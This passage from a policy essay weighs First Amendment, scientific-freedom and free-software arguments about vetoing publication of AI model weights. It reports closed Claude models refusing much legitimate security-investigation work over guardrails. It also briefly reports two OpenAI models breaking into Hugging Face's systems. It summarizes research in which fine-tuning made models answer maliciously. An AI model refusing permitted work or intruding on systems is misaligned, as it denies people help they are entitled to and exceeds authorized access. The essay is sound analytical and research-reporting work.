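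Work like this weakens the claim that people can learn nothing from weights, but it does much less to show that weights are speech. Rozenshtein had already accepted that experts could understand a model by running it or by "sophisticated computational analysis". A biologist can learn a great deal from a mouse, but that doesn't make the mouse a message from its breeder. The publisher would be helped more by evidence that researchers send each other weights to make a point about how models work, as cryptographers did with code. Some researchers do this when they publish a small model to demonstrate a finding, but it is harder to say the same of a company releasing its best model for millions of people to run.

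Rozenshtein says courts have wisely avoided treating object code as protected expression. But the Second Circuit was willing to protect it as well as source code, because a few programmers can understand it. If being understood by a few people is enough, better tools for interpreting weights could gradually strengthen a publisher's case for protecting them too.

### Whose speech a veto would restrict

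A veto on publishing weights affects people other than the publisher. In *AI & the First Amendment*, a presentation to Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) says the amendment protects developers, businesses that deploy AI, users and listeners. Not all of their claims support a right to publish.

The publisher's claim is the only one that protects publication directly. If releasing weights is speech, a rule against it restricts that speech, even if the developer may still sell access to the model. The Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that a restraint is less censorial because the speaker has other ways to express something. The claim fails if weights are more like a tool, such as a padlock, than like speech. Someone who wants to post a copy of a model they did not train cannot rely on the original developer's editorial choices, and would have to argue for a right to pass on another person's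 speech.

Researchers who study the inside of a model need its weights, but the weights do not have to be public. Researchers could work on them in a secure laboratory under an agreement with the developer. The argument from research access is therefore stronger against a rule that shuts out independent researchers than against one that stops general release. Whether the state may restrict research papers is a separate question about scientific freedom.

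People also use models to write letters, stories and political leaflets. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban that prevented this could violate their rights, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if the game's object code is not itself speech. The reply is that most users already rely on closed models and don't need the weights. This is less convincing for a dissident who wants to write on a laptop without a company keeping a record, and Coleman includes speaking anonymously among the rights at stake. Even so, an already published model that runs privately may be good enough for the dissident.

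Closed models also refuse some legitimate requests. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to closed Claude models to help investigate. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that the Claude models refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. A user whom every closed service turns away has a better argument that access to "some model" is not enough. The video game example also weakens Rozenshtein's position on this point, because a court would be unlikely to let officials ban one game on the ground that players can buy a different one. Officials would have to answer that the developer can still offer the same model through a service, but a small developer may not be able to afford to run one.

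Readers might have a right to receive text whether a person or a model wrote it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticizes an early ruling in which a judge said that a company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". Its author, Corbin Barthold, argues that outputs are protected. In TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, he says that most current proposals to regulate them, such as bans on AI companions for minors, would fail strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it.

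Peter Salib argued the opposite in 2024. He reasoned that nobody with a right to speak is speaking when an AI generates text, because the AI has no constitutional rights, its developer does not know what it will generate, and its user did not compose the answer. Barthold is more persuasive about readers, because a person can have an interest in reading something no human wrote. But even if he is right, a ban on publishing weights does not restrict what models may generate, and a reader can get the same answer from a closed service. The reader's claim would protect publication only if the ban cut off outputs that were available in no other way, or if officials imposed it because they disliked the model's outputs.

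People who want to receive files can claim a right to do so. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, is also a party to the New Jersey case, and its members want to receive and republish Defense Distributed's files. People who want to download weights could bring a similar claim, but it would add little to the publisher's because it too depends on the files being speech.

### Books, data and protest

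Under the encryption rules, the same code could be exported freely on paper but need a licence on a disk. Judge Nelson took this as a sign that officials cared about what the code did. The majority noted that the government had reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. Printed model weights would be an extreme case, because people would scan them and hardly anyone would read them. At four characters per weight and 3,000 characters a page, a model with a billion weights would fill about 2,700 volumes of 500 pages, and leading models are hundreds of times larger.

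Printing weights on paper should not by itself change the answer, then. The Third Circuit cites a case that distinguishes a book about mushrooms, which expresses ideas, from an aeronautical chart, which is more like a compass. Printed weights would mostly be like the chart. A textbook that printed the nine weights above to explain a calculation would be like the mushroom book, and no sensible veto would cover it. Muffett, in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, a blog post that reuses the title of Rozenshtein's essay and adds the word "poppycock", predicted that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. A T-shirt could express an opinion about AI regulation, but it is too small to hold the weights of a dangerous model.

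Scientific data is a harder case. Nobody can understand an earthquake by glancing at raw seismograph readings, but scientists routinely publish them. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, whereas they use readings to learn about the world. That distinction fits a general-purpose chatbot better than it fits weights that a university team publishes so that others can check its experimental results. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the team would have a stronger speech claim than a company that releases a similar file as a product. But a criminal can download either file, which makes it harder to write a rule. The team might be entitled to a hearing on its claim and still lose because of the danger.

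Someone who publishes weights as a protest has a real speech claim. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest export rules that controlled encryption but not certain other mathematical functions. He wanted to show that anyone could turn those functions into encryption. Someone might similarly release weights to show that a veto is futile or unjust. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment would apply but thinks the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. That seems right for a model that is dangerous to release, because otherwise anyone could avoid the rule by calling the release a protest. Officials would have a much weaker case if they allowed similar models and stopped only the protester's.

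### What each answer would mean for a veto

If courts treated weights as speech in the full sense, as Paradis wants, a law forbidding their publication would face strict scrutiny. Preventing an epidemic is plainly a compelling interest, and Paradis notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. The government would still have to show that its rule was narrow. A veto limited to models that give substantial help with biological weapons in careful tests might survive. One that covered every model above a certain size would probably fail, since many large models may not be dangerous. A licensing law would also face the heavy presumption against prior restraints and would need procedural safeguards, such as short deadlines and quick court review.

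If weights are partly speech and partly a tool, courts would likely apply intermediate scrutiny. Corley's defeat shows that the government can win under that test when it targets what a file does. But it would still need evidence. The Sixth Circuit quoted a Supreme Court requirement that the harms be "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule actually reduce them. Officials would have to show that the model adds to what criminals can already do, and that criminals would not simply switch to an equivalent Chinese model after a ban.

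A court could strike down a badly written licensing requirement even if weights receive only partial protection as speech. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the encryption rules without deciding whether strict or intermediate scrutiny applied. Its reasons were that the rules made people ask permission for scientific expression, gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked safeguards. Corley, by contrast, faced a ban that Congress had written and a court had applied, and no official decided in advance what he could post. Supporters of a veto therefore cannot assume that courts would uphold a licensing requirement wherever they would uphold a ban.

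If weights are not speech, courts would normally ask only whether the law has a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which governments can nearly always show. The publisher would lose the constitutional argument, but officials still could not use the rule to punish opinions. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on selling data about doctors' prescriptions, even assuming the data was a "mere commodity", because the state was trying to suppress marketing messages it disliked. A licensing office that approved a model friendly to the government and refused an equally capable critical one would invite the same challenge.

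For an ordinary commercial release, the publisher's claim looks weak under the Third Circuit's approach, because most people download weights to run the model. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning is more favorable to the publisher, but it concerned source code that programmers read and write. Unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise, the constitutional objection's first premise, that weights are speech, is therefore doubtful for the releases that a veto would most often target. The premise is stronger for weights that researchers publish to communicate a finding.

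## Freedom of scientific inquiry and public control of research

A developer who cannot show that weights are speech might still appeal to the freedom of science. Germany's constitution explicitly protects research (Wilholt 2006, *Scientific Autonomy and Planned Research*), whereas the U.S. Constitution does not. *Democracy, Individual Rights and the Regulation of Science* (Weinstein 2009), which makes the latter point, also explains that the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the U.S. Constitution implies a right to do research.

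"Freedom of inquiry" covers at least four freedoms: to choose a question, to use a method, to publish results, and to share instruments and materials. Governments already treat them differently. An American biologist may ask how anthrax kills and publish most of what she finds, but her laboratory must register with the government before it keeps the bacteria or sends them to a colleague. Methods are also restricted, and ethics boards must approve most American research on people before it starts. In *The New Censorship*, Hamburger describes this requirement as a form of licensing that may breach the First Amendment.

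Publishing weights mainly shares a research instrument, since researchers experiment on a model much as they do on a cell line. The weights can also be a result, when a paper makes a claim about a particular model that nobody can check without the weights. A biologist can publish a paper about a virus without releasing the virus, but a developer who publishes weights gives everyone the model itself.

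A veto would leave the developer free to choose research questions, train models and write papers. It would restrict outside researchers more, since some of their work requires access to a model's weights.

### The case for leaving scientists alone

In the 1930s the British crystallographer J. D. Bernal argued that society should plan science to meet human needs, and pointed to the Soviet Union as a model. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought this would wreck science. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) explains why by imagining a team that has to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. Dividing the pieces among the helpers fails because few of the pieces any one helper holds will fit together. The team does best when everyone works in sight of the others, so that each time someone fits a piece, the rest can see what to try next. If a director gave all the orders, the team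 could act only on what that one person noticed.

Scientists coordinate in the same way by reading each other's published results. Each knows a small area well and picks the next problem based on what others have just found. A central planner lacks that knowledge. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," Polanyi wrote. He added that nobody can foresee what research will be good for. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about technical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

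Polanyi's jigsaw argument gives a reason to publish weights, because published weights are like a piece that everyone can see. But he was arguing against people who wanted to tell scientists what to work on, and a veto on publishing weights does not do that. He also accepted that journals must reject unsound papers, which he called censorship, as long as scientists exercised this authority over one another. His relativity example also complicates his case, because the use that nobody foresaw was a weapon. If experts cannot predict the benefits of research, they cannot predict its dangers either, so early review of a line of research is unreliable. A finished model is easier to judge because testers can run it.

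Wilholt defends a more modest version. Planners make mistakes, so it helps if many groups follow different approaches, including unfashionable ones. Scientists choose different approaches without being told to, because credit goes to whoever finds something first. The argument works only where many groups can afford to choose their own approach. Space missions cost so much that someone has to select a few, so Wilholt concludes that space scientists cannot claim much autonomy on this ground.

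Training a leading AI model is similarly expensive, and a few companies decide which ones to build. Once the weights are public, a university group that could not afford to train the model can study it in its own way. Wilholt's argument therefore supports wide access to weights. It gives much less support to the developer's freedom to decide whether to publish them, since a developer can use that freedom to keep the model closed.

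### What a democracy may ask of researchers

Wilholt considers two other grounds for free research. One is that people need knowledge to run their own lives, so nobody should obstruct their search for it. This argument protects a person's own efforts but doesn't oblige anyone to supply the tools. The other is that voters need facts that the government has not selected. In 2006, for example, NASA shelved a nearly finished satellite that would have measured how much sunlight the Earth reflects, which is important in climate science. NASA cited the cost, but the administration was resisting action on climate change, and Wilholt thought political influence was possible. The satellite flew in 2015.

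This second ground is strong but covers only research that matters to political decisions. Studies of whether AI models are safe or politically biased clearly qualify. An office that licensed models should not decide who may do such studies, because a study might show that the office had approved something dangerous.

Wilholt (2010), in *Scientific freedom*, concludes that an appeal to scientific freedom should begin a public debate and never end it. Brown and Guston (2009), in *Science, democracy and the right to research*, reach a similar view from the theory of rights. They prefer an older republican view, in which rights are claims to membership of a political community, to the usual liberal view of rights as protection against interference. They give every citizen a general right to inquire, but deny that it covers all scientific research. They would judge claims to a right to research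 partly by what the research contributes to democracy.

Scientific value is a reasonable test for spending public money, but a risky one for a licensing office, which could refuse whatever it found unhelpful. *Ethical Oversight and Social Licensing of Portable MRI Research* warns that suppressing studies because officials consider them misguided or of little value would raise serious First Amendment concerns. Research that looks dubious now may turn out to be right. A body that approves weights should therefore rule on how dangerous a model is and let others judge its scientific value.

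The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives the public a larger role. In what he calls well-ordered science, researchers would pursue the questions that citizens with different needs would choose together after hearing experts explain the options and listening to one another. He meant this as a standard for judging real institutions and did not want to put research projects to a vote, since uninformed voters might choose badly.

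In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher (2001) also argues that John Stuart Mill's reasons for defending free discussion can count against some research. On Kitcher's reading, the freedom Mill valued most was the freedom to form and follow one's own idea of a good life. Suppose scientists study whether members of a disadvantaged group are naturally less suited to some sought-after job. The evidence will probably be unclear, and a careful reader would give the claim a probability of about 0.5. But many people already half believe it and will treat it as almost certain. Governments will then cut programmes that help the group, and some of its members will lose self-confidence. Evidence against the claim would bring them no comparable gain. The group can therefore expect only to lose from the research, so Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do it. He suspects that some work on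 race and sex differences fits this description.

Even so, he opposes banning it, because a ban would suggest that officials were hiding an unpleasant truth, which would strengthen the prejudice. In *Two Millian Arguments*, Eigi looks for another remedy in the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that science corrects its biases through criticism from people with different points of view.

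Neither point carries over well to dangerous weights. A model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous because it works, whatever people believe about it, so withholding it does not make it more dangerous and criticism does not make it safer. Kitcher imagines a closer case in which scientists discover that cooking the right mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish causes an explosion far bigger than the one at Hiroshima. He thinks even the firmest believers in free science might agree that this research should stop. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) calls such knowledge a "recipe for ruin", meaning cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage. Nielsen says none is known today but expects someone to find one eventually.

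Most dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Kitcher's explosive stew is an exception, since it has no good use and nothing is lost by giving it up. A capable model has many good uses, and those deciding whether to veto its publication have to weigh them against the possible harms.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known modern dispute over dual-use research concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. By 2011 two teams with American government funding had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They wanted to know whether the virus could cause a pandemic and which mutations to look for in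 infected birds. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. It feared that someone might use those details to make a virus that could start a pandemic. The board could not block publication, but both journals held the papers back. They asked the government for a way to pass the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those monitoring outbreaks in poultry.

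In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would do more for public health than publishing partial versions immediately.

The board met again at the end of March and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The revisions had made the risk look smaller. Fouchier now stated clearly, for example, that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Board members also heard more about how the details could help people watch for dangerous strains. American freedom-of-information and export laws had hindered the plan to share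 details privately, so the choice was between publishing everything and publishing very little. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who voted with the minority, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to get the result they wanted. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June.

The researchers' own pause lasted about a year instead of the planned 60 days. It stopped the experiments quickly, but it bound only those who agreed to it, and they decided when it ended. The board's review delayed publication by several months and led to clearer papers. But it began after the experiments were finished, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference.

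The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence within days, so the requirement had little effect on what he published. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether a scientific paper can need such a licence.

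Nobody has traced an outbreak to either paper, but this is only modest evidence that the board was right to change its mind, since few people have the skill to repeat the work. The board faced a harder decision than the editors of an American journal in 2005, when the government asked them not to publish a study of how terrorists might poison the milk supply. Weinstein reports that the editors delayed the study, found that anyone could get the critical information through a simple Google search, and published it.

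### American rules on pathogen research since then

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and began to review risky proposals one at a time, though only a handful went through that review. A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

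The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, until a new policy was ready. By July the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Officials missed the order's September 2025 deadline for the replacement policy.

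This history supports Emerson's worry about cautious officials. A pause that nobody has to justify case by case can halt useful work and outlast its deadline. The rules also work mainly through federal grants, so a privately funded laboratory can often continue. The 2025 order called for a plan to close that gap. Public funding would give the government even less control over AI, because the companies that train leading models do not depend on research grants. A veto on publishing their weights would have to rely on law or on the companies' cooperation.

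### Making AI research secret

Some people would restrict the research behind model weights as well as the weights themselves. Their precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, the law the government used against *The Progressive*. It treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Mark and Scher describe a similar system for AI, in which agencies could classify research findings, and publishing them would carry the same kind of penalties as publishing other classified information. They compare computer chips to the fissile material in a bomb, and better algorithms to nuclear science.

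Mark and Scher call this a classic prior restraint because it forbids private people to publish ideas, and they expect that the government would have to meet Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. They treat a licence for releasing models as an administrative prior restraint, a permission scheme that courts can accept if it has procedural safeguards. They also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but probably not the weights.

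The labels can mislead, since the licensing of books was the original prior restraint. But the distinction is sound where it matters for science, because a veto on publishing weights still allows researchers to publish papers. Other researchers can use a paper on a training method to choose their next problem, so classifying it would remove a piece from Polanyi's jigsaw. It would also hide work from people trying to make AI safer, who often rely on the same methods.

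A veto that covers only the publication of model weights may not stay that narrow for long. If rivals can soon catch up by using published methods, the veto's supporters will have a reason to restrict those methods too. Mark and Scher already present licensing and classification as a pair. Liberals who accept a narrow veto can reasonably ask what would stop it from spreading to research.

The nuclear record is also weak evidence for secrecy. Mark and Scher point out that no terrorist group is publicly known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, but they concede that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. They also concede that the basic science was public before the war and that building the weapons required huge facilities. Secrecy is also difficult to enforce, because a trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak. Officials therefore often prefer internal discipline to prosecution.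 Such discipline threatens a government employee's career but doesn't affect a university researcher who never had a security clearance.

### Do safety researchers need published weights?

Some recent safety research would have been impossible through an ordinary chat service. Early in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They first showed this in a closed model, GPT-4o, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, but they could not use it to see what had changed inside the model. Later that year Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues looked inside an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family that had been through similar training. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with the malicious answers, and removing it eliminated most of the bad behaviour.

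In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues published a study of three open-weight models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta. They found an internal measure of how far a model had drifted from its usual character as a helpful assistant. When they limited the drift, the models gave fewer harmful answers. This study also required reading and changing the models' internal activity as they ran.

For a third study that needed weights, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained their own fairly small models in 2025, using text from which they had filtered out material about biological threats. They then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, and found that the filtered models resisted this for much longer than models with other safeguards.

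None of these studies required the most capable model in the world. A veto that covered only a few top models would not have prevented any of them, and researchers can still do similar work on models that are already public. The claim that safety research depends on publishing every new model is therefore too strong. But a finding about a small model may not hold for a much larger one, and some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, which are the ones a veto would withhold.

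Structured access could fill part of the gap by letting vetted researchers examine a model on computers that its developer or a public body controls. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already lets scientists read and alter the internal activity of large models running on its machines. It hosts open-weight models, but a developer could offer the same tools for a closed one.

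Who controls access matters more than the software. A developer could turn away its critics, watch their experiments, or demand to approve their papers, and a government could favour researchers who support its policy. In either case, the evidence would no longer be independent. An outside body would have to choose the researchers, and the developer would have to keep old versions available so that others could repeat the work. Supporters of a veto should also have the access system running before they rely on it, since the biosecurity board recommended sharing details with vetted scientists before anyone had found a lawful way to do it.

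Even fair vetting would hold back some research, because it favours people with an institution behind them and a project they can describe in advance. Anyone can download published weights and try an idea that no committee would have approved. As with Polanyi's jigsaw, nobody knows beforehand which helper will spot the next fit. That is a good reason to publish most models, but slower research by fewer people seems justified when careful tests show that a model would substantially help someone cause an epidemic.

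## Free software and the right to run and modify a model

Long before anyone published the weights of a large model, some programmers argued that people should not need permission to try things on their own computers. Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, started the GNU Project in 1983 to write an operating system that anyone could use, change and share, and founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985. "Free" refers to liberty, so a free program can still cost money. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that a program's users must have, numbered from 0 because the project added the most basic one last.

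| Freedom | With a program | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Run it for any purpose | Run the weights on your own machine without telling the developer why |
| 1 | Study it and change it | Inspect the internals, fine-tune the model, remove its refusals |
| 2 | Pass on exact copies | Upload the weights to another site |
| 3 | Pass on changed versions | Publish the fine-tuned model |

Stallman defends these freedoms on moral grounds. People who cannot change a program have to accept whatever its developer put in it, such as a feature that reports on them. This control gives the developer power over users, which is why the GNU Project calls such a program "an instrument of unjust power". Most users cannot write code, but they benefit when someone who can removes a bad feature and shares the result.

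The GNU Project argues that software is much easier to copy and change than chairs or sandwiches, and that users as well as developers should enjoy this advantage. This responds to a possible objection that people also depend on refrigerators they cannot redesign, yet nobody thinks the manufacturer is oppressing them. The argument is stronger for a small model than for a leading one, which few people have the hardware to run.

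In 1998 a group of developers adopted the name "open source" to stress the practical benefits of sharing code, such as finding bugs sooner and splitting the cost of development. Someone who supports open source for these reasons can accept a veto on a particular model if publishing it would do more harm than good. Stallman's argument for free software does not depend on whether sharing produces better software, so evidence about harms and benefits cannot settle it as easily.

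A model that refuses some requests can still be free software. Under the GNU Project's definition, a program that rejects certain inputs does not violate freedom 0, because users can change it and share the fix. The developer may build in refusals but may not forbid users to remove them or require users to report doing so. The freedom to remove refusals is among those that most worry supporters of a veto.

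### What counts as a model's source

To change a program, users need its source code, which the GNU Project defines as the preferred form of the program for making changes. For an ordinary program, this is the text that programmers write. A model has no obvious equivalent, because developers write the training code but produce the weights by running that code on data they have gathered.

Volunteers who maintain Debian, a free operating system, argued in 2025 about what counts as the preferred form of a model for modifying it. Some said it was the weights, because people who adapt a model usually start from them. Stoutner (2025), writing on Debian's mailing list, thought the training data should count too. LWN describes a proposal under which a model trained on private data would not be free, even if its weights had a free licence.

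*The Open Source AI Definition*, which the Open Source Initiative finished in October 2024, takes a middle position. It requires developers to publish the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They do not have to publish all the data. The definition also leaves open whether weights need a licence at all, and FOSS Force (2025) connects this gap with the severe criticism the definition received.

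The same month, the Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced a stricter preliminary position, under which a machine-learning application is free only if users also get its training data and the related scripts. The foundation's slides for a 2025 talk at FOSDEM, a developers' conference, explain that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. A commenter in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* gives a practical reason: for many models, most of the work is collecting and cleaning the data, and outsiders cannot join in if they never see it.

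People routinely fine-tune models without the original training data, so the French consultancy inno3 went too far in June 2026 when it compared weights to object code and argued that people cannot modify them without the information used to produce them. But someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on stolen medical records, or to build a version trained without them, does need the data. Both sides at Debian were therefore partly right, and the form people prefer to work from depends on the change they want to make.

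Most people could not afford to train a leading model, so having everything needed to retrain one would give them little control over it. The weights are far more useful to them, even though the Free Software Foundation would not call a model free if only its weights were published.

The terms were still changing in 2026. According to a forum post by jomaris, ministers from the G7 countries approved a shared vocabulary in May that they had developed with the Open Source Initiative. Under this vocabulary, a model is "weights available" if its licence is proprietary, and "open weights" only if the licence is open source. Developers of a fully open-source model may withhold training data only when publishing it is legally or technically impossible.

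By the foundation's standard, most models that a veto would cover are not free software, even when their weights are public. The foundation's supporters therefore cannot call a typical veto a ban on free software, although a veto could also stop a release that included all the data and code. A criminal needs only the weights, so the danger doesn't depend on whether a model counts as free software. Nobel and colleagues recommend judging each part of an AI system separately, because publishing the data and publishing the weights have different benefits and risks.

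### From a user's freedom to a right to publish

The four freedoms are claims that users have against developers. In Stallman's view, a developer who gives people a program without these freedoms wrongs them. But the GNU Project lets people keep their own modified versions private, so it does not treat every failure to publish as a wrong. The Open Access Tracking Project's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) records that the Free Software Foundation appealed to Anthropic in March 2026 to share its models, training settings and code. The appeal asked a company to publish, which is different from asking a government to allow publication.

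The GNU Project's definition of free software contains little about governments. The project accepts that developers cannot override export controls, and requires only that they not make obeying those controls a condition of the licence. This may be partly because governments rarely threatened free software as a whole. Nobel and colleagues point out that governments restricted narrow kinds of code, such as strong encryption, but never came close to outlawing open-source software in general.

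To argue from the four freedoms to a right to publish weights, someone would need to show all of the following:

- People have a moral claim to control the software they depend on.
- A veto on publication violates this claim.
- The claim holds against governments as well as developers.
- Only publication to everyone can satisfy it.
- Other people's safety does not outweigh it.

The claim to control software is strongest for people who cannot easily stop using it. A hospital that relies on a model to write patients' notes has good reason to want a copy that no company can alter or switch off. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays can switch to another chatbot.

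It is harder to show that a veto violates the claim. Stallman's argument concerns people who run a program they cannot change, and someone who never receives a model is not in that position. After a veto, the developer may sell access instead, and people whose jobs come to require the model will have to use it on the developer's terms. They would be in the same position if the developer had decided to keep the model closed. If the veto wrongs users for this reason, so does that decision, and the law might then have to force companies to publish, which few liberals who object to prior restraint want.

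Stallman's worry about power applies to governments too. An office that decides which models people may run has power over them, and they cannot switch to a rival office. But a government also has duties to people who never use the model, and users can have strong rights against whoever controls their software without having a right to endanger others.

A developer can also give people control over a model without publishing it to everyone. The hospital could run and change its own copy under an agreement not to pass it on. This agreement would violate freedoms 2 and 3, and other hospitals would not get any improvements the hospital made. They might also be unable to get a copy if the developer preferred large customers. Despite these losses, the hospital would still control its own computing.

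The Free Software Foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons not to release training data such as personal medical records, though it would still call the resulting application nonfree. If patients' privacy can justify withholding data, the safety of people who might die in an epidemic can surely justify withholding weights. Stallman's supporters could answer that the developer should make this choice voluntarily. That is a reasonable position, but it rests on a general presumption against state coercion, which does not follow from the four freedoms.

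### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Some developers publish weights but try to control what people do with them. The RAIL Initiative formed in 2019 to promote Responsible AI Licenses, which forbid certain harmful uses, according to its *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. It gives the example of a tool for diagnosing cancer that could also power a surveillance system. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and many of DeepSeek's models have also carried restrictions on use.

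These licences violate freedom 0, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, including bad ones. When someone proposed a similar licence to the Open Source Initiative, Piana (2023) replied on its review list that the restrictions broke two of the initiative's rules, which forbid open-source licences from discriminating against groups of people or fields of work.

Stallman thinks such conditions would achieve little and could wreck the free software community. A large system may combine hundreds of programs by different people. If one program's license bans military use, another's bans animal testing and a third's bans gambling, anyone who uses the whole system has to obey all three. Each programmer would also be making rules for strangers, and programmers may disagree about what counts as harm.

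In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called RAILs unethical as well as nonfree. In a post quoted at length in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, it objected that these licences do not require developers to share the training data, settings and code that users need to control a model. A company could therefore use the word "responsible" while keeping its power over users.

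Critics reply that free software's advocates have ignored the people it harms. *What's wrong with ethical software licensing?* blames freedom 0, which it compares to a version of free speech that protects people who harass others and incite violence. The developer mjg59 (2019) makes a milder criticism of copyleft, the rule that anyone who passes on a free program must pass on the same freedoms. He argues that copyleft ensures your neighbour can share your code but does nothing to stop the neighbour from using it to take away someone's other freedoms. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, defends responsible AI licences as a way to spread control over AI among many people.

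There is also a dispute about whether the licences work. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, rejects the idea that courts would automatically ignore vague ethical terms. But in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell doubts that the people who wrote one popular RAIL meant to pursue anyone who broke it. *New Tools are Needed* concludes that researchers still need to study how effective such clauses are.

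Use restrictions in a licence probably do most to restrain a company or police force that has lawyers and a reputation to protect. They will hardly deter someone planning a mass killing, and the developer may never learn who has the weights. Such restrictions are therefore a poor substitute for a veto on publication where the danger is catastrophic misuse.

A person can oppose these licences without opposing a veto. Singhal (2024), of the Free Software Foundation Europe, argues that checks on ethical use belong in regulation, not in software licences. On this view, a RAIL is objectionable because a private developer makes rules for everyone. A legislature has a better claim to do so, at least for the people who elect it. But Singhal was discussing how people use AI, and a veto goes further because it also stops harmless users from getting the model.

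### Right-to-compute laws

Some American states have tried to make the freedom to use computers a legal right. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". These resources include hardware, software and machine learning. A compelling interest must be one "of the highest order" in protecting the public, and the government must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The act's examples of such interests include preventing fraud, protecting people from deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres.

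Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, say such laws protect people from needing a government "permission slip" to develop and use AI. Morabito, of ALEC, a conservative group that writes template bills for state legislators, says in *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire* that the laws move the burden of proof from the citizen to the government.

The Montana act also requires operators of AI systems that run critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy after deploying the system. It dropped an earlier version's requirement that operators be able to disable the system. The enacted text does not require operators to keep a way for humans to take control in an emergency, although Lee and Castro (2025) report in *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* that it does.

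Other states have considered similar laws. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) counted two bills in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia that appeared to follow ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*. One of the New Hampshire bills passed the House unanimously, according to ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026). It would have been the second such law in the country, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) shows it went to further study and did not pass. An Idaho bill would have stopped state and local governments from restricting the development, training or use of AI, but Lee and Castro found it had not moved since reaching a committee in February 2025.

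Montana's act would not stop a federal veto. It applies only to state and local government and explicitly does not override federal law, which no state could do anyway. A federal licensing law, an export control or a law carrying out a treaty would therefore apply in Montana as it would elsewhere.

The act might make it harder for Montana itself to veto publication, but even this is uncertain. It protects owning and using computational resources and does not mention a right to publish them. A developer could argue that posting weights is a way of using them, and the act lists permits and tests among the government actions it covers. The state could answer that the act protects only use for lawful purposes, and that publishing without approval would no longer be lawful. A court might reject that answer, because it would let the legislature avoid the act's limits just by banning an activity.

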